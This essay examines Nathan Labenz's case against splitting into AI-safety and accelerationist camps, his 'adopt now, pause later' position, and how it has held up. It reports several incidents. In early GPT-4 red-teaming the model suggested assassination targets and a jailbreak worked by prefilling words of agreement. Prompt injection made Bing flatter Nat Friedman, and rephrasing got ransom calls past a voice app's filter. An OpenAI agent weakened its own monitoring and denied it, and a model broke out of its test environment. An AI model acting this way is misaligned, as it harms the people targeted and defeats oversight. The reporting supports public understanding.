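# Nathan Labenz's case against taking sides between AI safety and accelerationism

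## Who is Nathan Labenz, and what dispute was he addressing?

Nathan Labenz is a technology entrepreneur from Detroit and the host of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about artificial intelligence. In January 2024 he appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. He argued there that people who worry about AI and people who want it sooner were splitting into hostile camps before anyone understood the technology. He partly agrees with both sides, and wants people to use existing AI quickly and widely but developers to be cautious about much more powerful general systems.

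AI safety advocates prioritize preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including from systems humans can no longer control. They disagree about whether to pause development. Accelerationists want companies to develop and deploy AI faster and oppose most new restrictions on it.

Rob Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, recorded his conversation with Labenz on 27 November 2023 and split it into two episodes. Episode #176, released just before Christmas, is mostly about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Labenz's argument against taking sides is in #177, released on 24 January 2024.

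### Waymark, the podcast and GPT-4

Labenz studied chemistry at Harvard, founded several technology products and settled on Waymark, which makes video adverts for small businesses. As he told it in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*, Waymark began as a do-it-yourself tool, and many customers got stuck because they did not know what to write. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could give them a passable first draft. Labenz rebuilt the company around generative AI, rather abruptly by his own account, and in 2022 he handed the chief executive's job to a friend so that he could work on the technology itself. He noticed that AI was getting better at producing the script, pictures and voice for a video advert all at the same time, largely because the models shared a basic design.

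Labenz started The Cognitive Revolution in 2023. He calls himself an "AI scout", someone who finds out what AI can do and reports it accurately without campaigning for a side. The writer Julia Galef coined the term "scout mindset" for the general habit. For a while he aimed to have no major blind spots anywhere in AI, but he thinks that became impossible for any one person during 2023. He still works as a scout on his show AI in the AM. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026) condenses a week of the show, in which he and his guests argued over new models and whether the industry could agree to pace itself.

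Labenz got his first close look at a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, in 2022. OpenAI gave Waymark, a small customer with a record of useful feedback, early access to what became GPT-4. Labenz asked to help with safety and joined the "red team", a group of outsiders who probe a model for dangerous behaviour. He dropped his other work and tested the model for two months. In the first of his two episodes with 80,000 Hours, he said that it beat the average person at most tasks and came close to experts on routine ones, but did not produce new scientific insights.

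It was also under almost no control. OpenAI had trained this version to maximise the scores that human raters gave its answers, which rewarded it for satisfying any request, good or bad. When Labenz posed as an anti-AI radical looking for ways to slow the field down, the model suggested assassination within a few exchanges and named targets. OpenAI then supplied a "Safety" edition that was supposed to refuse such requests. It refused a blunt question about mass killing, but answered if Labenz added a few words of agreement at the start of its reply.

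Labenz nevertheless judged that OpenAI could release GPT-4 safely, because he thought the model too weak to cause a catastrophe even without safeguards. He worried about its successor, since the models' power seemed to be growing much faster than control over them. OpenAI staff told him that they had a plan but could not describe it. On the advice of friends in the field, he took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not tried it. The company soon dropped him from the programme for talking to outsiders.

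He kept quiet about this for a year, and in that time his opinion of OpenAI rose. The company launched ChatGPT on a weaker model with visibly better safeguards, and it promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future systems. In August 2023 he wrote to Wiblin that he could hardly imagine "a much better game board" for the arrival of human-level AI. He still complained that a phishing prompt he had reported during the testing, in which the model plays a criminal coaxing personal details out of a victim, worked on version after version. This account relies on Labenz's own recollection. He allowed that his memory of the board member's words may have changed with retelling, and he later accepted that he had seen only a small, early part of OpenAI's safety work.

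### The camps and their divisions

Dividing the debate into two camps simplifies it considerably. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier (2023) distinguished people concerned with far-future risks from people alarmed by today's chatbots and deepfakes, and also found business and national-security motives. In *The AI safety debate is confusing. Here's our guide to the different factions*, McQue (2026) also rejected the idea of two opposing sides.

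Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the safety camp to a techno-optimist mailing list of the 1990s, where the young Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to reach superhuman AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky later became the best-known advocate of stopping AI development, and a community grew up around his writing and the website LessWrong. A second network formed around effective altruism and the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has put more than $530 million into reducing risks from AI. Coefficient Giving also funds Justen's employer, as Justen discloses. The two networks quarrel, sometimes bitterly, over Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Many people in Yudkowsky's circle consider Anthropic hypocritical for building the technology it warns about. People nearer the funder tend to see it as a careful developer that can do safety research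 at the frontier and put pressure on its rivals.

The same split ran through the public statements of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that "we need to shut it all down". Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign the letter. But in May Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who agreed that the danger was real could still disagree about whether to stop. Calls to stop have continued, and in 2025 NPR reported a warning from Nate Soares, co-author of *If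 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that time was running out.

Researchers on ethics and bias, such as Timnit Gebru, belong to neither camp. They share the safety advocates' distrust of unregulated AI but object that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Justen observes that this group tends to dislike AI products more than safety advocates do, many of whom are happy to ride in a driverless taxi.

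eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide from the news agency AFP, places the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, on the accelerationist side. They accuse safety advocates of providing cover for large companies that want regulation to crush smaller rivals. They also make a moral argument, summarised by Prospect, that if AI will save lives, we owe it to future generations to get there sooner. Their motives differ. An investor defending start-ups against compliance costs may not share the cosmic ambitions of the movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc.

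That movement is hard to define. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic history in The New Atlantis from early 2024, says that one of the movement's pseudonymous founders, "Beff Jezos", announced it on Twitter in May 2022 and later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. *Forbes* identified him in December 2023 as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The movement's name is a dig at effective altruism. In a live Twitter discussion in March 2023, preserved in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff recalled that the founders had bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety".

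Wiblin realised after the recording that he and Labenz had talked about e/acc at length without ever defining it. In his introduction to the episode he offered three meanings, depending on whom one asks:

- a meme on Twitter;
- an attitude that favours rolling out technology quickly to get the benefits sooner;
- excitement at the prospect of AI displacing human beings, because AI will be better than us.

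The founders' own theory gives some support to the talk of displacement. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use more energy, and that life and intelligence result from that tendency. They see capitalism as continuing it, because competition moves resources towards the organisations that use them best. They also borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. In their view, regulation slows civilisation down because it reduces variety. None of this requires replacing humanity, but they add that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and that parts of the movement, including Jezos, consider themselves post-humanist. It is also unclear why anyone should base what they want on a tendency in physics. One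 reader illustrated this problem in a comment with a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the universe would rather recycle her nutrients.

Other statements by the founders are milder. Asparouhova quotes bayeslord, another founder, insisting that e/acc does not oppose alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. An informal Twitter poll of supporters split about evenly between left and right, though that may only reflect who answered. Any such balance did not last. According to Justen, fewer people call themselves e/acc now than in 2024, and much of the movement's spirit has passed into the "Tech Right" around President Trump.

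### What changed during 2023

By the time of the interview, the argument had reached Washington. Congress had held hearings, and in the spring Altman had told senators that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent problems. In the summer, leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, including independent testing of their most powerful models before release. In the autumn, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a level that Labenz expected perhaps ten companies to reach within a year or two. On 17 November, OpenAI's board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Many onlookers saw the firing as a battle between safety and speed, but Wiblin stressed that practically everyone involved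 denied this.

In January 2023, Labenz wrote his first Twitter thread, a reply to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had complained on a podcast that the field was toxic and full of ideological wars. Labenz wrote that he saw enthusiasts and researchers sharing discoveries and "largely cheering each other on". When he reread the thread at the end of the year, he no longer felt that way. People were still cheering each other on, but he also saw a hostility he had not noticed before.

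Wiblin's example was more recent. A stranger on Twitter had invited him to an e/acc gathering in London, knowing he did not share the movement's outlook, and he thought it sounded fun. He told Labenz that two weeks later, going would have felt like "a political statement". If his dates are right, Altman was fired during those two weeks.

These are impressions, and neither man had counted hostile posts or surveyed anybody. Neither saw the debate from a typical position, as Labenz got most of his AI news from Twitter and Wiblin avoided it as far as he could. The evidence for Labenz's starting point is also thin, since it comes from his first day of posting, and Marcus was describing the same field in the opposite way at the time. Semafor was already sorting the industry into factions on 31 March 2023. The quarrel probably existed well before the autumn and then drew in more people.

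### Why the debate soured

Labenz tentatively attributed the split to things "starting to get real". He thought that once the government took an interest, people fell back on the habits they bring to every other political question. He also blamed a few loud individuals, above all Andreessen, whose manifesto that October had named enemies, and he compared the dispute to the quarrels over Covid vaccines. The timing only partly fits his explanation, because factions had formed by March, before the White House commitments or the order. But the pause letter, published that month, asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, so state action was already a prospect before the government had done very much.

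Wiblin put more of the blame on Twitter. He argued that it rewards quips that humiliate opponents, and that people who find this unpleasant leave, so the remaining users are those who mind it least. In his experience, the same people are far more reasonable by phone or email. Labenz largely agreed, and mentioned the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who disagree sharply about AI risk but don't attack each other's character. But Labenz had also received plenty of abuse on Facebook during the 2016 election, some of it from people he knew in real life. And Twitter's design was much the same in January 2023, when he found the site delightful. The platform is therefore a better explanation for nastiness in general than for the timing of this dispute's turn, unless the gradual departure of milder users caused the change.

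The arrival of attention-seekers fits the timing better. ChatGPT had turned AI into a business opportunity, and Labenz saw the field filling with anonymous accounts and people selling courses on how to get rich. A day or so before the interview, someone had boasted of using AI to copy a competitor's articles and "steal" its search traffic, and had offered to teach others how to do it. Labenz thought the post had drawn millions of views. It took no position on AI risk, so it is better evidence of noise than of hostility, though he suspected that people with these incentives would take extreme positions on anything.

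Prospect raises the simpler possibility that people arguing about the future of humanity will naturally get heated. Labenz granted something like this to both sides. He disliked safety advocates calling Altman a mass murderer, but he thought the writer Erik Hoel had made a decent case for using alarmism to get the public to care. He could see accelerationists as raising an alarm too, about progress the world might never get. He thought each role was defensible by itself but the combined effect was bad, and he had no answer to that. Wiblin replied that shock makes sense for reaching people who have never thought about AI, but most of these posts reached only followers who thought about little else.

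## What does Labenz argue, and does he still hold it?

Labenz thinks people should find out what AI is before they take sides over it. He asked listeners of 80,000 Hours to imagine that aliens had landed on Earth. People would presumably want to know whether the aliens were friendly before deciding how to respond, and it would be absurd to spend that time calling each other enemies. He said AI systems are aliens that humans created, and that even their developers don't really know why they behave as they do.

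AI also fits none of the usual political divisions. Labenz attributes this to its uneven abilities, which give people both an example and a counterexample for almost any claim about it. In the 2024 interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, he said chatbots were helping him understand technical papers that had come out days earlier, so the models could not have memorised them. Yet models also got wrong how a man gets a sheep across a river in a boat that holds them both. They answered as if it were the famous riddle in which the man also has a wolf.

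Labenz concludes that people should judge each question about AI separately and learn about AI by using it. He tells beginners to start with subjects they know well, because otherwise they cannot tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. He also thinks that much of what people expect from the future already exists, and that an accurate picture of the present would therefore change many opinions.

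One weakness of the alien comparison is that companies choose whether to build the next AI system, while aliens would arrive whether we wanted them or not. That choice is a large part of what accelerationists and safety advocates are arguing about. Anyone who waits for better understanding while the companies keep building in effect lets them go ahead. Labenz's call for a pause partly answers this objection.

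His own later experience raises another difficulty. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Success without Dignity?*, recorded in February 2026, he said that well-informed people had all brought their forecasts forward but, despite years of new evidence, still disagreed almost as much as ever about AI and what would happen next. He added that somebody who expected human-level AI in 2035 now counted as a sceptic, though that date had seemed aggressive five years earlier.

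He described a workshop on this problem at CSET, a Washington think tank. As he remembered it, the conclusion was that the participants held theories that could explain away almost any new fact. Some always expected another bottleneck to slow AI down, while others pointed to all the bottlenecks AI had already overcome. If that is right, scouting can correct a politician who thinks an ability AI already has is decades away, but it may not get the camps to agree.

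### Self-driving cars

Labenz's main example of judging a technology on its own merits is the self-driving car, which he wants sooner. Many people already die on the roads, so a car that drives more safely than a human saves lives even if it sometimes kills someone. In early summer 2023 he borrowed a friend's Tesla and let it do most of an eight-hour trip. It drove at 84 miles an hour on a 70-mile-an-hour highway because he hadn't changed his friend's settings. The self-driving system worked in darkness and light rain but cut out in a thunderstorm, and it tried to stop on an exit ramp because of a confusing sign.

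Labenz thought figures from Tesla, Waymo and Cruise showed that their self-driving cars were at least roughly as safe as human drivers. He acknowledged that the companies had produced these figures themselves and that the self-driving systems could switch off in difficult conditions. His eight-hour road trip without a crash adds little evidence, since most people can also drive that long without crashing, and he was watching the car closely.

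Labenz says a car does one thing and is "not going to start doing science one day by surprise". He thinks a system that can do science and pursue any long-range goal someone gives it belongs in a different class, because people could lose control of it. He complained that people adopt their coalition's view on questions with no obvious connection, and he uses the car to show that one person can be impatient for one kind of AI and wary of another.

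This is a good argument against the idea that everyone must be for or against AI as a whole, but it doesn't justify all of Labenz's enthusiasm. The AI doctors and coding assistants he wants people to adopt run on general-purpose models. A self-driving car can't take over the world because it can only drive, but a chatbot that gives medical advice can also write software. To call the chatbot safe, he has to argue that it is still too weak to do much damage, and that may stop being true.

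### Adopt now, pause later

He made that argument on *Consistently Candid*, a podcast hosted by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse. The interview dates from about June 2024, since Labenz says OpenAI had announced its new voice feature a couple of weeks earlier, and that announcement came in mid-May. Hastings-Woodhouse asked about his description of himself as an "adoption accelerationist and hyperscaling pauser". Hyperscaling means training a model with perhaps 10 or 100 times more computing power than the last one.

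The first half of the label reflects Labenz's view that existing models could do far more than they do now. He told 80,000 Hours that AI could do a first screening in Detroit, where city staff have too many case files to work out which benefits each resident could claim. In the 2024 interview he described how OpenAI had given GPT-4 extra training in law for the start-up Harvey. He guessed that this took 10 to 20% more computing power, and recalled that evaluators preferred the result to the standard model more than 90% of the time. By his estimate, people preferred the newest general version of GPT-4 to the original only about 70% of the time.

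He also wants companies to release models early, because nobody knows how people and AI agents will react to each other, and it is better to find out while the tricks people play are still harmless. For example, Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, hid a line on his website telling AI agents to praise his looks and intelligence, and Microsoft's Bing did so.

Labenz doesn't defend careless products, however. In 2024 he and a few volunteers tested apps that clone voices and make phone calls. He could usually clone Donald Trump's or Taylor Swift's voice at the first attempt, and most of the calling apps he tried accepted instructions to make ransom demands. When he complained, some developers blocked the word "ransom", but he got round that by rephrasing the instructions.

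The second half of the label depends on what he calls a "sweet spot", in which models are powerful enough to be very useful but too weak to escape control. Testing GPT-4 had convinced him that AI had just entered it. He thought "1 more turn" of scaling would probably be fine too, giving models that could do a day's work without inventing bioweapons or taking over cloud computing systems. After that he would probably endorse a pause, to give researchers time for interpretability, the study of what is happening inside a model. Anthropic had just found the internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude and strengthened it until Claude could talk about little else. Labenz hoped researchers might one day weaken dangerous patterns in the same way.

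Labenz saw no chance of stopping the next round of training, which was already under way. But he promised to reconsider when it ended, and said that at some point he would be willing to chain himself to a fence.

Labenz thinks the two halves of his position support each other. He argued that if people realised how good current AI was, they might be content to live with it for a while before anyone built something ten times bigger. But adoption also encourages companies to build bigger models, because customers' payments help them finance the next round of training and persuade investors to fund the rest. Labenz imagined an agreement under which companies would use their chips to serve existing models to the public. Without one, a company with growing sales has every reason to train bigger models as well.

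By August 2026 the sales were growing. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz recalled that OpenAI had reported more revenue in the last month than in the previous quarter. Labenz himself treats buying AI as a way to back a developer. In February 2026 he said he would give Anthropic more of his business if the government punished it. One can consistently want both fast adoption and a pause, but fast adoption makes a pause harder unless something else holds the companies back.

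It is also hard to tell when "one more turn" is over. In *Is AI Slowing Down?*, Labenz and Torenberg (2025) discussed the claim that progress had stalled. The conversation first appeared on the podcast of Andreessen's firm, where Erik Torenberg works, and the transcript is in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is AI Stalling Out?*. Labenz explained that OpenAI had trained a much bigger model, GPT-4.5, which knew more obscure facts than its predecessors and scored about 65% on a very hard trivia test, against about 50% for the o3 generation.

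But GPT-4.5 cost more than ten times as much to use as GPT-5, and OpenAI withdrew it. Developers were getting more for their money from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. AI therefore moved far beyond GPT-4, but not simply through the increase in size that Labenz had planned to watch for.

### Where he would put the controls

Labenz describes himself as broadly libertarian, and he told 80,000 Hours that governments could realistically control AI only "at the very high end". In 2023 a frontier model needed tens of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips, at around $30,000 and 700 watts each. A site with 20,000 of them is hard to hide because the chips alone draw 14 megawatts, before counting the cooling. But anyone could adapt a small public model on a desktop computer, and he feared that heavy rules on ordinary users would push them into pooling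 their machines to train models out of sight.

For ordinary products, he mostly trusted liability law, under which developers would pay when their AI hurt someone. He thought this might be enough on its own, though he expected Washington to do more. Liability law is less convincing for the extreme risks that worry him, because no company could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe. He also backed the historian Yuval Noah Harari's proposal that AI should have to identify itself as AI. His 2024 tests of AI calling apps support the idea, because some of the apps would deny being AI if he told them to.

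He praised the reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in President Biden's executive order for sparing small developers, and he liked the order's much lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained on biological sequences. No human can read DNA fluently, so he expected AI to overtake us at that sooner than at language.

Hastings-Woodhouse raised the main objection. She had seen that people could now reproduce GPT-2, an advanced model in 2019, for $20, and she worried that a laptop would eventually be able to train a GPT-4. Labenz answered that efficiency gains require a lot of data and expertise. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, which is more than a home computer can store, and the best methods take expert teams to find and apply. He guessed that the public would need a couple of years to catch up with what the leading companies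 had internally.

Even if nobody trains a frontier model at home, more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less computation and so stay below a fixed threshold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and less than 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> the year after.

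Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, confirmed in December 2026 that this had happened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that most recent gains in capability had come from better algorithms, and that Anthropic had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of its 2026 models, including some that had advanced the frontier. Biden's threshold would not have covered those models even if President Trump had not revoked the order in January 2025.

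This seriously weakens the rule Labenz praised, but it weakens his wider point less. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and companies need a lot of it for experiments as well as for the final training run. A regulator could probably still find the leading companies by their data centres, but it could not judge how dangerous a model was from the size of one run. Labenz's estimate of a couple of years also looks too long, since the best openly available models are now only months behind, though large Chinese companies built them rather than hobbyists.

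### His warning thresholds

In 2023 Labenz listed things AI might start doing that he wanted the world to notice as soon as they happened: deceiving its users, making discoveries no human had made, carrying out large projects by itself, and developing lasting goals of its own. He also treated smaller kinds of misbehaviour as an early sign of whether people's control over AI was keeping up with its power.

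Labenz had never seen GPT-4 deceive its user during his testing, and he had not yet looked into early reports of deception from the safety group Apollo Research. But in October 2026 ABC News reported, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that an OpenAI agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour, so the case doesn't show a settled plan to deceive.

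The clearest change is in original discoveries. In 2023 Labenz could name only one possible "eureka moment" from a general model, when GPT-4 wrote better instructions than human experts for scoring a robot hand as it learned to twirl a pencil. By October 2025 he thought AI was beginning to contribute to the hard sciences. In November 2026 The Quantum Insider reported that an AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run (*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*).

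Labenz expected autonomy to grow gradually, and it has. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents were much worse at some kinds of work than others.

A more worrying case came up in The Cognitive Revolution's August interview with Mowshowitz. During a test of its hacking ability, an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mowshowitz, the environment had internet access and nobody checked on it for a week. Labenz pointed out that the more careful OpenAI turned out to have been, the more frightening the result would be. He also feared that an equally persistent model with the same level of skill in biology might have got somebody to make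 a virus for it.

That model was pursuing a goal OpenAI had given it, so it doesn't show that AI has developed goals of its own, for which there is less evidence. Apollo Research found in October 2026 that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, without prompting, how its behaviour in training would shape later models. The study, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, suggests that the model was trying to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. This occasional reasoning falls short of the consistent motivations Labenz had in mind.

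These cases make it hard to say that AI is still in his sweet spot. In 2024 he imagined pausing with models that worked reliably for a day but rarely had original insights and could not break out of their own systems, and developers have since gone past that point.

### What he has kept and changed

Labenz still holds most of the adoption half of his argument. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI AMA*, from around the end of 2024, he worried that teachers' unions and doctors would keep AI out of classrooms and hospitals, much as fear had held back nuclear power. In October 2025 he was concerned about Senator Josh Hawley's proposal to ban self-driving cars. By February 2026 he had relied heavily on AI during his son's cancer treatment and judged the latest models equal to the hospital's senior doctors. He still opposed any rule that would stop chatbots from giving medical advice or therapy.

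His stated estimate of the chance of catastrophe hasn't changed either. He put it at 10 to 90% in both 2024 and February 2026, to express radical uncertainty. He could change his mind a lot without leaving that range, and he says he has become somewhat more optimistic. He once expected that teaching AI what people value would be very hard, but in February he said he would sooner trust Claude with his email than a human assistant he had interviewed a couple of times.

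He also called scaling laws, the regular link between computing power and performance, "protective". The most advanced systems still needed huge resources despite efficiency gains, so he expected several rival systems to hold each other in check and thought it unlikely that one would suddenly overpower everything else. He granted that people might still lose their place in a world of competing AIs.

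Labenz has changed his mind about the US government more than once. He said shortly before President Trump's second term began that the new team's seriousness about AI had exceeded his expectations. By February 2026 he was siding with Anthropic against the Defense Department over mass surveillance, and he opposed nationalising the AI companies because he didn't trust the people in charge. He still wanted the government to slow the race between companies and deal with the most extreme risks, including secretive attempts at recursive self-improvement, where AI helps to build better AI. He also applied his alien comparison to foreign policy, saying that "the real aliens" were the AIs, not the Chinese, and that he would rather try to cooperate with other humans than race them.

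Labenz has become less definite about a pause. In his introduction to the August 2026 interview, he wrote that safety advocates had clearly been right to worry about AI taking extreme actions in pursuit of arbitrary goals, and that recursive self-improvement seemed to be starting. These are close to the conditions under which he had promised to reconsider. He asked Mowshowitz when it would be time to move to "global pause advocacy", but did not say that the time had come.

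Labenz has difficulty partly because he can't define what a deal should forbid. OpenAI had recently cut its prices, apparently because one of its models had improved the software that runs its models. Labenz wants cheaper AI so that more people can use it, but this was also AI improving AI. He said the best he could do was recognize recursive self-improvement when he saw it.

He suggested that companies could start with narrow, temporary promises. For example, two of them could agree that for six months they would not train models on how much money the models make in the real economy, because he thought such training would teach them to deceive. Mowshowitz hoped companies were already avoiding this without an agreement, and warned that bad incentives could get into training even when developers tried to keep them out.

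## How do accelerationists answer, and did their rhetoric backfire?

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a manifesto for technological progress in October 2023. Labenz told 80,000 Hours that he agreed with 80% of it, maybe even 90%, and he shares Andreessen's regret that the world has so few nuclear power plants. But he thought Andreessen had made the debate worse by talking about "the enemy" and listing the people he counted as enemies.

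Labenz misremembered the list slightly. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen writes that "our enemies are not bad people" but bad ideas. He names stagnation, central planning, monopolies and the precautionary principle, which says roughly that people should hold a technology back until they know it is safe. But he also blames a six-decade "demoralization campaign" conducted under names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". Andreessen thinks that people who believe such ideas suffer from resentment, and he offers to help them out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". At least some of the people who work in those fields probably took this personally.

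He is harshest about delay, writing that any slowing of AI will cause deaths and that blocking an AI that would have saved lives is "a form of murder". Labenz disliked hearing safety advocates call Sam Altman a mass murderer, and this is much the same accusation, aimed at people who would slow AI.

### The venture firms' pledge

Labenz's main example of accelerationist hostility came a month later. On 14 November 2023 the investor Hemant Taneja announced a set of voluntary commitments from Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit he had co-founded. More than 35 venture firms and 15 other companies had signed. They promised to:

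- commit to responsible AI in general, including internal governance;
- be appropriately transparent and keep appropriate documentation;
- forecast risks and benefits;
- audit and test their products;
- keep improving in response to feedback.

Labenz thought this was mostly standard practice, and pointed out that each company could decide what "appropriate" meant. Taneja had even warned that regulation might slow innovation and make America less competitive. But he thought investors should work with Washington to prevent that, and the Biden administration had given feedback on the commitments, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023).

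E/acc accounts and people at a16z were furious, where Labenz would have expected a few likes and a few more signatures. Some told founders never to do business with the signatories, and others posted their emails cancelling meetings with them. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) reported that Andreessen's response was "Absolutely not". Labenz compared the reaction to a self-driving car company responding to a fatal crash by telling the public to suck it up.

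Some of the criticism had more substance. *Responsible Innovation Lab*, a Ben's Bites newsletter item about the row, objected to the protocol's vague definitions and restrictive approach to testing. The calls for a boycott seem to have had little effect. In *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler later counted over 100 venture funds and other technology organisations among the signatories.

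### Why Labenz and Wiblin expected a backlash

Labenz thought this was a terrible strategy for avoiding regulation. The government has the final say, the public is uneasy about AI, and he sensed that many people in Congress regretted leaving social media alone. They might let the industry police itself if it could show them sensible standards of its own, but if it responded with abuse even to voluntary standards, they would conclude that they couldn't trust it. He therefore expected hostile rhetoric to bring about the heavy or badly designed rules that accelerationists feared. He found the hostility especially odd coming from a16z, which was eager to work with the Defense Department on weapons.

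Wiblin thought the most likely cause of a crackdown was a disaster, such as a cyberattack that shut down important systems or a pandemic engineered with AI. Public opinion could then change suddenly, even if nobody in particular was to blame. So people who dread heavy regulation should look for what he called "keyhole solutions", the smallest rules that would prevent such a disaster.

Nuclear power is the usual precedent. *PauseAI and E/acc Should Switch Sides*, a post on LessWrong, uses the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima to suggest that both movements may be working against their own aims. One reader pointed out that all three accidents happened at civilian plants and that the comparison leaves out the nuclear arms race. An AI disaster might likewise bring strict rules for commercial products while militaries kept developing AI.

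Wiblin admitted he was tempted to let Andreessen insult the Senate, since people shouldn't interrupt an opponent who is hurting his own cause. But he had second thoughts, because angry senators could easily pass rules that burdened developers without making anyone safer.

All of this assumes that the rhetoric was meant to influence Washington. Labenz also suggested that the rhetoric might be good for "deal flow", because ambitious founders may prefer an investor who talks like that. Axios similarly said that investors on both sides were advertising their firms to start-ups whenever they announced their values. If Andreessen was mainly talking to founders, he may have been willing to annoy some legislators.

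### The accelerationists' case

Labenz had heard the accelerationist case from the founders of e/acc before he criticised their tone. He debated Beff Jezos and bayeslord for more than two hours in *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, an episode of the Moment of Zen podcast from 11 March 2023. They discussed whether safety was the wrong way to think about AI, whether society would botch AI as it had botched nuclear power, and what harm comes from dwelling on the dangers. The debate took place ten months before Labenz's 80,000 Hours episode, so it wasn't a reply to that episode, but accelerationists have continued to make the same arguments.

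*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) makes the most careful argument about the harm of delay. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded a start-up that sells training environments to AI labs, was answering a well-known argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that extinction would deprive humanity of such a vast future that even a tiny reduction in its probability outweighs the benefits of getting technology sooner.

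Barnett replies that this argument works for an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind, but not for AI, because machines that killed everybody would presumably build their own civilisation. He still considers human extinction an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive now. But he thinks it should be weighed against the lives AI could save, and any AI powerful enough to wipe us out could also do a great deal for medicine.

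He thinks, for example, that delaying AI by one year would be worth it if that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would not accept a ten-year delay for a reduction of one percentage point, because he thinks nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

Barnett's method doesn't obviously favour speed, though. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have saved all of them, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of the world's eight billion people. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If that risk is 10%, the bottom of Labenz's range for catastrophe, a year of safety research would need to remove only about a thirteenth of it for the delay to save lives on balance.

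Barnett doesn't believe this. He thinks extinction is very unlikely and that delay would hardly change the odds, because people made aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia safe by using them and fixing what went wrong. Labenz gives a similar reason for releasing models early. But one of Barnett's readers objected that people find it harder to adapt when change is very fast. Engineers can also study a plane crash and improve the next plane, but they might not get that chance after losing control of a very powerful AI.

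Barnett also raises a problem for Labenz's attempt to separate useful AI from dangerous AI. When a reader suggested speeding up specialised scientific tools and slowing down general models, Barnett replied that general-purpose agents would do far more for human health, because new treatments also need things like factories and supply chains. In his view, the abilities that make these agents useful also make them risky. This doesn't affect Labenz's case for self-driving cars, but it means a pause on general systems could delay large health benefits.

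Accelerationists also worry about who would be in control. In the March 2023 Twitter discussion that diyhpl.us transcribed, Beff argued that people who want to slow technology down really want to control it, since a varied and fast-changing economy is hard to direct from the top. His example was the pandemic, when China imposed one policy nationwide while American states tried different ones and could learn from each other. Bayeslord was alarmed by a paper in which Bostrom discussed global surveillance and world government as protection against dangerous inventions. He saw wealthy people with similar ideas gaining political influence, and didn't want to live in a panopticon.

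Beff, whose real name is Guillaume Verdon, has since founded Extropic, which is developing a new kind of AI chip. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) introduces an interview in which he discussed a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the American right to bear arms. He wants human-level AI to arrive quickly, without any single company or government controlling it.

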